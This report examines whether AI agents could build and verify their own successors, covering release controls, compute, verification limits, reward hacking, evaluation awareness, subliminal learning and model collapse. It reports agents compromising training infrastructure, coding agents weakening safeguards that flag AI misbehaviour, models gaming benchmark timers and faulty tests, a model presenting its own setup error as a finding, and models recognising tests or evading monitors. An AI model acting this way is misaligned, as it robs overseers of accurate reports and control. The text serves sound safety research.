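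People still have to decide what behaviour to reward in post-training. Agents that worked alone in PostTrainBench did this much less well than people. People also maintain the environments in which models practise, which can fail in ways that ordinary software rarely does. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which provides isolated software environments where agents can run programs during reinforcement learning. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows to fit the new limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

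People decided to stop the training, and the agents involved probably could not have made that decision. A closed loop would need another part of the system to detect the intrusion, halt the training and repair the environment without weakening the new restrictions.

The agents succeeded unaided in only 25% of OpenAI's tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which is the work of running a trained model to produce answers for users. This code has to be fast and correct across many chips at once, and a fault may appear only under heavy traffic.

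This weakness matters even for a model that is never released. A successor can't start work on the next model until inference code serves it to the agents' scaffolds. Reinforcement learning also needs inference, because the model has to produce answers before it can be rewarded for them. If agents usually fail at this code, a company can't let them build successors unsupervised, even if they monitor training runs well.

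Yet agents can be excellent at repairing an existing serving system. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Each fix dealt with a known type of error, and the error count showed whether it had worked. A new serving system has no such list of faults, which may partly explain OpenAI's low figure.

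### Interpreting results

AI agents have become very good at repeating an analysis. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Agents scored about 20% in 2024 and close to 100% fifteen months later. The harder part of research is deciding what a result means, whether to believe it and what to do next.

Anthropic has tested the last of these. It took 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher had pursued a direction that led the session off course. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It favored Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best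 in April 2026, 64% of the time.

These numbers do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic says this makes the comparison unfair. Nobody tested what the models would have done at the many points where the researcher chose well, and a model that often suggests a change of direction might do poorly there.

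The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same moments. But with only 129 cases, chance alone could move either score by about eight percentage points. The judge also belongs to the same family as the models it was judging, so it might prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

Epoch AI tested six models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects, analysing data, designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

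Epoch's staff graded each piece of work by hand against a list of requirements. In the November test, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. The two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so such benchmarks can evidently miss a large difference in the quality of real work. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a task with a more definite answer.

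An error of judgement can spoil an experiment that runs without technical faults, as a case from the October round shows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person with some experience would probably have suspected the limit first.

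In a self-improvement loop, an agent that made the same mistake could set up a test badly and reject a good training method. The next agent would then read that the method does not work. A large group of agents might repeat the experiment and catch the error, but only if some of them had a reason to doubt the first result.

A score of 65% on Epoch's test does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automating a job, because the model may have met the easier requirements and missed the most important ones. Hong and her co-authors say that every piece of work in their October test would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. However, the average score understates how much of the work AI can do, because the test leaves out tasks that models have mastered. Epoch removed a basic charting task, for example, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at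 the first attempt.

The leading score has also risen quickly, from 65% in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a set of 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, to 82% less than a month later. Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks resemble only part of the work inside a large developer. But they include much of the work that is hardest to grade automatically, where the companies' own figures are least informative.

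### Approving release

Release is the step that people most clearly keep for themselves. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI confines the model to closed environments without live internet access. Before and during internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

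The company's leaders decide whether to deploy a model, and a committee of the board oversees them. Agents can run tests and summarise the results, so they may supply much of the evidence, but they have no authority to approve a model. Internal deployment deserves at least as much attention as the public launch, because it lets staff use the model to help build its successor.

At OpenAI, both software and people can stop a training run. The software halts the job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training. When a person orders a halt, a central system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. A fast automatic stop makes it safer to leave agents working alone, but a person still has to decide when the work may resume.

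### Steps people keep by choice

If the work would fail without a person's intervention, AI systems are unable to do it alone; otherwise, involving a person is a choice. Records of how often people change the outcome would therefore be more informative than records of how often they are present.

Google DeepMind's 88% combines changes that a person rescued with changes that a person only guided, so it does not show how often the AI needed rescuing. Anthropic's records are more helpful, and show that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most complex work. The Rundown AI gives an example in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval was a matter of policy, since the company could have let Claude deploy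 the repair itself.

By this standard, people probably still have to choose research directions, interpret ambiguous results and write much of the serving code. They control releases, pauses and many code approvals because the companies want them to. People do much of the remaining work for both reasons. For example, a person may watch a training run because agents miss a fifth of the problems and because the company would not leave such an expensive run unattended anyway.

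When people carry out a step because developers don't trust an AI system with it, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the developers' choice or the system's inability. An agent may have the skill to make a decision and still make one its developers would not accept. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI, as the company disclosed on 20 October. An agent that can edit a safeguard has the technical ability to maintain one, but that does not make it fit to do so alone. A company that keeps a person in the process for this reason is responding to a real shortcoming of the system.

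Policy can also change faster than agents' abilities. A company under pressure from competitors could drop an approval step in a day, so if policy alone keeps people involved, full automation might come with little warning. A step that agents cannot do would take longer to automate, because researchers would first have to improve the agents. Outsiders can only partly check how much the present division of labour already speeds up development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

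### Chips, power and money

AI already helps design the hardware it runs on, as AlphaEvolve does at Google. Chip design fits easily into a software loop because its product is a file. Before anyone makes a proposed circuit, engineers can simulate it to check that it gives the right answers and estimate how much space and energy it would need.

Turning a chip design into silicon takes a factory with specialised machines, very pure materials and staff to look after both. Making a batch of advanced chips usually takes months, and building a new factory takes years. So even an agent that could design a perfect chip overnight would have to train its immediate successor on the chips already in the data centre.

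Electricity supply is similarly slow to expand. An agent can schedule jobs to waste less power, but it can't connect a data centre to the grid. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, the growth of power grids and interconnect bandwidth (how fast chips can exchange data) among the possible limits on progress. It adds that a sudden drop in the supply of computing power or electricity would slow development. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

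People still handle purchasing, mainly because someone has to commit the company's money. An agent could compare suppliers and draft a contract, but the company's officers are responsible for the debt, and the supplier wants their signature. This does not prevent AI systems from building better successors through software improvements alone.

Dividing up the chips a company already has determines which experiments can run. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, which slowed that line of research. Other models received 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the fall. A system building its successors without people would have to make this kind of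 choice continually.

Anthropic wants developers to report how they allocate their computing power, partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other parts of AI research. Wheatley quotes the company as saying it could be a "critical lever" in any agreement to slow development. This would work even if agents did all the research, because they would still need chips.

Buying hardware can influence research too. Chips differ in memory, speed and the operations they handle well, so an order placed this year can favour some architectures over others for several years. If people choose the chips with a particular kind of model in mind, they do part of the design in advance. An agent could still build its successor without further help, but it would choose among the designs that run well on the hardware people bought.

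## Whether an AI system can verify its own successor

Once an agent has trained a successor, something has to decide whether the new model should replace it. The rest of the loop depends on this decision, because a search can keep only the improvements that its evaluator can distinguish from other changes. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating tests for AI agents, points out that a loop can establish whether an attempt succeeded only through its tests. If a test is flawed, the loop optimises the flaw instead of the task, and benchmark tests have such flaws even after costly expert review.

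Most ideas in AI research fail, so even an evaluator that rarely passes bad changes can accept more bad ones than good ones. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes to a training recipe and 10 of them help. An evaluator that accepts all 10 but also passes 5% of the rest will accept about 60 changes, about 50 of them useless or harmful. An evaluator that missed half of the good changes but never passed a bad one would only slow progress. The AI-written tests in *Veritas* mainly made the safer kind of error, rejecting correct solutions.

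### Capability, safety and judging ability

Accepting a successor involves three judgements. The first is whether the new model is more capable than the old one at the work it will do. The second is whether it is safe, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended, including in situations nobody tested. The third is whether it can reliably evaluate its own successor.

A developer can compare the capability of a model and its successor by giving both the same tasks. Safety is harder to measure, because the failures that matter most may be rare, or may appear only when misbehaving would give the model an advantage. A model's ability to judge other models' work can also change independently of its capability and safety. A successor might write better code than its predecessor but grade code more leniently. Every later decision in the loop would then depend on a worse judge.

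Current systems mostly automate judgements about capability, and only where the answer is easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) looked at 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% measure progress against something a machine can score, such as a test suite, an answer key or a multiple-choice label. These systems make real improvements, but they can verify only what those formats can measure.

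### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematical proof is the strictest test of a successor. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof search, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its goal, which is expressed as a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. It must also prove that searching longer for a better rewrite would not be worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that the program cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

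The guarantee covers only improvement as the axioms define it. If the utility function rewards a high test score, the machine will provably get better at the test, whether or not the test measures anything useful. The machine might also never rewrite itself, because a useful rewrite may not have a proof short enough to find.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, sets a more general limit. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to performing better than the current system, since some programs would do so and others would not. Suppose a perfect checker for improvement existed. For any program P, one could write a successor that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does its tasks better than the current system. If P never finishes, the successor never does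 any tasks. The successor is therefore an improvement exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

This rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but a loop does not need one. Its checker could return "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and the loop could discard every candidate that gets "cannot tell". Compilers do something similar when they reject any program whose data types they cannot verify, including some that would have run correctly. A developer can also ask a narrower question, such as whether the new model solves more of a fixed set of 1,000 tasks, with an hour for each. That question always has an answer, because the time limit ends every run.

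The main obstacle to verifying a bare model is the number of possible inputs, not the theorem. A model that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so a tester could in principle try them all. But if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens. Any real test covers a negligible fraction of them, and the tester has to assume that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

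Zhang and colleagues discuss a further limit on judging a successor's ability. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that conditional for every statement could prove everything, including falsehoods. So a consistent Gödel machine cannot prove that everything proved by a successor with the same proof rules is true. It can still prove that a particular rewrite is useful. The limit matters little to today's loops, which do not rely on proofs, and human mathematicians work under it too.

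### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Real evaluators don't provide proof, but some are much better than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, sorts evaluators into four levels of reliability.

Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, are the most reliable kind. When a model learns by inventing mathematical statements and proving them, a proof checker can score every attempt without accepting a false proof, however long the process runs.

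The next level is execution feedback, which comes from running something and measuring the result. AlphaEvolve evaluated its kernels this way. But passing the tests does not prove a program is correct, and a long enough search will usually find ways to exploit a fixed benchmark.

Learned judges are models that grade other models' output. In one influential study of chatbots, the judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, but they also favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. A learned judge becomes less reliable when another model is trained heavily to score well with it. The real quality of that model's output improves at first and then declines, while the judge's scores keep rising.

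Self-assessment, in which a model relies on its own confidence or consistency, takes the fewest resources and is the least reliable form of verification. In Chen, Wang and Qu's Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the revisions add more new information again.

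Chen, Wang and Qu report that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement tend to use the most reliable evaluators, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. This may be partly because gains are easier to demonstrate in fields with good tests. More reliable evaluators also cover fewer tasks. Proof checkers work for mathematics and some software, while a model can be used to evaluate work in any field, but less reliably.

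The ordering also assumes that someone has already chosen what to measure. Models are poor at judging even a proposed research direction. In SoundnessBench, twelve frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and were consistently more optimistic than the expert reviewers. It is even harder to notice that a question is no longer worth asking, because a loop can keep scoring well on it long afterward.

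### Why the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody could have read all of it, yet Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks.

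Nobody had to trust Claude either. People had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement that takes up a tiny fraction of those 17 million lines, and that the checking program worked. After that, Claude's mistakes and intentions didn't matter, because the program would have rejected a proof with an invalid step. A self-improvement loop would ideally have this kind of evaluator, because it lets a less capable system, or even a simple program, verify the work of a far more capable one.

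No such checker exists for the claim "this model is better and safer than the last one", mainly because nobody knows how to state it formally. Even a modest rule such as "never help anyone to steal" would need a definition of helping and stealing that covers every possible conversation. A proof is also complete when the checker receives it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on people, websites and other agents it has not yet encountered. Programmers can structure software to make it easier to verify, but training produces billions of weights without that structure.

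A proof checker such as Lean can verify part of what a successor does. If the new model proves theorems that the old one could not, it has improved at mathematics, and Lean can settle whether each proof is correct. But a successor also has to choose experiments and interpret ambiguous results, and Lean cannot check that work.

### Gaming the score

In most AI research, a program evaluates results by measuring something, and agents often raise the measurement without improving the thing being measured. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. All three models tested (Fable, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5) tried to change what the timing software measured. Fable did so most persistently and ingeniously, but it was also the only one to find a solution that genuinely broke the record. The software credited the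 three with similar improvements of 22.0%, 22.9% and 23.4%, though against different earlier records, so no one could have identified the real advance from those numbers alone.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how much checking even a simple benchmark needs. The company's system proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next ones. One of its tasks was Karpathy's five-minute training exercise, which dozens of people and hundreds of agents had already worked on together. Recursive had to remove minor reward hacks from the group's best solution before comparing it fairly with its own system's solution. It then ran the cleaned-up version ten times with different random starting points, to average out luck. The prediction error was 0.9372 bits per byte of text, against 0.9109 for the solution from Recursive's system.

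Recursive also screens its own system's results for reward hacks and lucky runs before counting them as progress. This is good evidence that an automated loop can make verified capability gains on a well-chosen task. But Recursive picked its three benchmarks partly because they had clear measures, little random variation and evaluators it could harden against gaming, and few decisions in building a frontier model have these features.

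A score can also mislead even when the agent does not game it. In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) had agents improve the training of simulated robots. In a plug-insertion task, one change made the robot push deeper, which raised its reward while both measures of success fell. Measuring success separately from reward exposed the problem, but a loop that kept any change that raised the reward would have accepted this one.

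Agents do not reliably notice a broken evaluator. In *Research loops*, agents received a measure that always returned the same number, whatever the model did. Some never noticed, while others noticed, tried to repair it, and eventually turned to hacking the evaluation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents could check one another's work, but doing so can also spread bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that passed the faulty test anyway.

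Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating could also start without an example. Adding one sentence to say that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68.

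In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly all the cheating, but this did not stop other agents from cheating. The reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, however, and showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected".

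Whether a successor would also learn to cheat matters for the self-improvement loop. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the difference nearly vanished, at 39% compared with 32%. This result is reassuring about passing on notes, but Vaid leaves open what happens if accepted cheats enter the data developers use to train the next model.

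The effect also varies widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in real laboratories. But the results show that how a model behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a fleet, where a successor would work.

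### Models that recognise tests

In a safety test, unlike a speed test, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on an evaluation in which models faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target they had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

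The fall from 48% to zero might mean that the model's aims improved, or only that it became better at spotting evaluations. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that some of the company's tests are contrived and easy to recognise. In about half of the cases in one of these tests, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" and says it is harmless in itself, but that a model would need it to get around safeguards. The company also warns that training may teach a model to stop writing such thoughts down, so fewer written remarks would not prove that the model had stopped having these thoughts.

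Developers can look inside the network for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than the previous model did. Models have also sometimes evaded the systems that monitor them.

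When these models suspect they are being tested, their good behaviour is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. They might have behaved just as well without the suspicion, so this does not show that they are hiding bad aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An AI system verifying its successor would have the same difficulty, and perhaps a worse one, because a more capable successor would probably be better at recognising its predecessor's tests.

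### Traits that pass through training data

A successor can also acquire a trait that inspecting its training data would not reveal. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers picked up the trait. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and found that it can also pass on misaligned behaviour.

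van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. In the most striking case, a student that trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student with an ordinary teacher. The same method barely affected another model, Ministral. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's, it did hardly better than chance, so filtering the data would not have helped.

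Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers with the prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without that prompt, close to the 9% before training.

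*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) suggests that a teacher model can pass on its preferences without writing the training data. In the study, a student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw only its own writing and the scores, yet in 17 of 48 settings its preferences shifted measurably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi did not detect the effect when the judge came from a different model family.

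The danger for a self-improvement loop therefore depends on the successor's relationship to the models that train it. Most of these students began as copies of the teacher or judge. Developers usually pretrain a new frontier model from random weights and update all of them, which makes hidden transfer less likely. It is more likely in post-training, because a company may well use one version of a model to grade the next. All the recent experiments used small models, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

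Testing a successor for its predecessor's known faults may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, which a test for the teacher's trait would miss. A partial remedy is to look for the traces that training leaves in the network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes how researchers can reveal an implanted trait by comparing a model's internal activity before and after training. An AI system could run this comparison as easily as a person could if it kept the earlier version of the model.

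### Harder tests and hidden tests

The most obvious response to gaming is to build better tests. NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises evaluators to make sure that their scoring measures what they intend and that the models being tested can't subvert it. Evaluators can also hide the tests that decide the outcome. Vaid recommends that a system label work "accepted" only after the work passes hidden tests, because the label contributed so much to the spread of cheating.

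This can work for safety as well as capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, and the gains held on tests the agents had not optimised for. Agents can therefore already reduce some safety problems that people have defined and can measure.

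A test stays hidden only if agents can learn little about it from their scores. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents never saw the correct answers but could submit as many attempts as they liked. Anthropic found that limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extreme, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. Hiding a test also does not make it more relevant, and the agents in AIDE² still produced kernels whose gains vanished in real training.

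Tests also become less useful as systems improve, so a loop would need to replace them. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) proposes a Red Queen Gödel Machine, which holds its evaluator fixed for a while so that scores remain comparable, then upgrades it once the agents have mastered the current level. A-EVO Lab's *A-Evolve-Training* reports a loop that did something similar without being told to. It detected that its usual score had become misleading and accepted a change that lowered this score but improved performance on an external target. This counts against the idea that only people can notice a bad measure. But the loop could check its score against the external target, and no such target exists for whether a successor has the intended aims.

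### Independent judges

A model and a judge that share weights tend to miss the same errors. The judge can give a high rating to a confident mistake, which training then reinforces. Epoch AI's finding that models rate their own output above better human work is consistent with this. A judge from another model family should help, and Kim and Choi's results suggest it would also be less likely to pass on hidden traits.

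Models from different companies are only partly independent, though, because they learn from much of the same text. An independent judge may also know too little. Jaiswal points out that an agent can know more about its own actions and intermediate results than whoever evaluates it, which gives it an opportunity to mislead them. Complete logs narrow this gap, but the judge still has to understand them. And as the successors improve, the outside judge will fall behind unless someone upgrades it too, and that upgrade would also need to be verified.

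### Specifications that a computer can check

Formal methods could cover more of the loop, even without a definition of a good model. A developer could try to prove that an optimised kernel computes the same function as the original, that an agent's software environment blocks all network traffic, or that no agent has permission to edit the timing software. Such proofs would eliminate whole classes of reward hacking, including the kind the three models attempted in the image-classifier contest. AI systems that can write millions of lines of checked mathematics should be able to do much of this work.

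The proofs would apply to the software around the model, but not to the choices the model makes within the limits that software allows, such as writing a misleading summary of an experiment or grading the next model leniently. Human developers cannot prove anything about those choices either, and they release new models based on tests, monitoring and judgement. An AI system would not need a complete proof to replace them as verifier, but it would have to be about as good as they are at noticing when a reassuring result is wrong.

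## Whether a loop without outside input improves or degrades

A loop that can verify its successors still needs something for them to learn from. Frontier models first learned from text that people wrote. If AI systems took over their own development, they might train each generation mostly on material from the previous one. The main theoretical objection to full closure is that this cannot work, because a system that learns only from its own output gains no information about the world, and small errors accumulate until its successors have drifted from the truth or lost most of their variety. The objection is sound for a loop that receives no outside information, but a self-improvement loop may not have to be closed in this way.

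### How copies of copies lose variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained generation after generation on model-made data. It can happen even without a neural network. For example, we can draw ten random numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fit a new bell curve to them using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. We can then draw ten numbers from the new curve, fit a third curve to those, and so on, without going back to the original.

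The fitted variance is too small on average, because the ten numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With *n* numbers, each generation keeps on average (*n* − 1)/*n* of the previous variance, so after *k* generations the average is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*k*. Larger samples slow the decline:

| Numbers drawn per generation | Average variance after 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
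|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects this bias, so the average variance over many runs stays at 1. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and even if the factors average 1, their product tends to shrink. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. The average stays at 1 because a few runs have very large variances.

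Each fit also moves the mean by a small random amount, and nothing corrects these shifts, so the mean settles at an arbitrary value as the spread disappears.

Something similar happens to words. If a rare word is missing from one generation's text, the next model never learns it and no later model can recover it. Suresh and colleagues show that a word that occurred λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* generations. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, but the guaranteed minimum falls to about 10% after a hundred. Because real training sets are enormous, the researchers expect common words to last a very long time, provided that models learn about as well as the best statistical methods.

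### What happens when real data stay in the mix

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2024 *Nature* paper that showed it in language models as well as simpler ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the two stages they identified: rare events disappear first, and later the output loses most of its variety.

In most of the early experiments, each model's output replaced the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the old data, using series of small language models trained on simple children's stories. Prediction error rose from generation to generation when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories joined the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the original data did not have to come from people, only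 from outside the loop.

A simple linear model explains the difference. If the data are replaced, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, and the total error grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the *n*th batch is 1/*n* of the data, so its noise adds about 1/*n*² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

Keeping old data prevents a steady decline, but it does not produce progress. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. Generating more data each time can also limit the decline. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that if the sample doubles with every generation, the error in the bell curve's mean never exceeds twice its original value. After 20 generations, though, the sample would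 be about a million times its original size.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows how much new real data a loop needs to approach the truth when it fits a bell curve to its data. The loop keeps all its data and adds a batch in each generation, and the samples are not labeled as real or generated. Let *r*ₜ be the real share of batch *t*. If all batches are the same size, the fitted curve converges on the true one exactly when the sum of *r*ₜ/*t* over all generations is infinite.

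Any fixed share passes this test, even 1%, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly enough, like 1/log *t* but not 1/√*t*. But convergence may take impractically long. Once more than half of each batch is synthetic, convergence slows as the synthetic share rises.

*Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising. Like most research on collapse, the proof assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data, but developers usually do.

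In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the digits deteriorated badly. When an outside verifier discarded the poor ones, the digits became sharper, until they looked comparable to those from a generator trained on the full set of 60,000 real images. The verifier only accepted or rejected each image, but its decisions gave the generator information it lacked.

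Yi and colleagues also prove that, over many rounds, a simple regression model converges on the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens, but not where the model ends up.

### Zenil's argument for collapse

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, extends model collapse into a general argument against recursive self-improvement. Let *P* be the true distribution of data in the world and *Q*ₜ the distribution that model *t* has learned. The next model trains on a finite sample from the mixture

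*r*ₜ*P* + (1 − *r*ₜ)*Q*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is again the share that comes from outside. A perfect learner would reproduce this mixture exactly. If *r*ₜ stayed at 10%, each generation would close a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the truth. If *r*ₜ were zero, the model would copy itself forever.

Real learners make small errors, and the outside data pull the model back toward the truth. As *r*ₜ approaches zero, this pull weakens and the model drifts at random, as the mean of the bell curve did. It also keeps losing its rarer outputs because each sample is finite.

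Zenil also appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A successor that learns about the world only from its predecessor's output cannot contain more information about the world than its predecessor did. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy cannot restore a line missing from the first copy.

The argument assumes that an autonomous system must eventually rely almost entirely on its own output, so that *r*ₜ goes to zero, and that the loop does not keep its earlier data. The second assumption matters because Turgeman and Tirer show that a loop that keeps all its data can avoid collapse even as the outside share goes to zero. A small outside share can also be a lot of evidence, since one percent of a trillion tokens is ten billion.

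Zenil has since revised the paper with Uthamacumaran and Ozelim. They now call the earlier claim about a vanishing share too strong, and they distinguish using less human labour from using less outside evidence. The distinction is important for full closure, which requires only that people stop intervening. A fully closed loop could therefore still receive more outside evidence every year.

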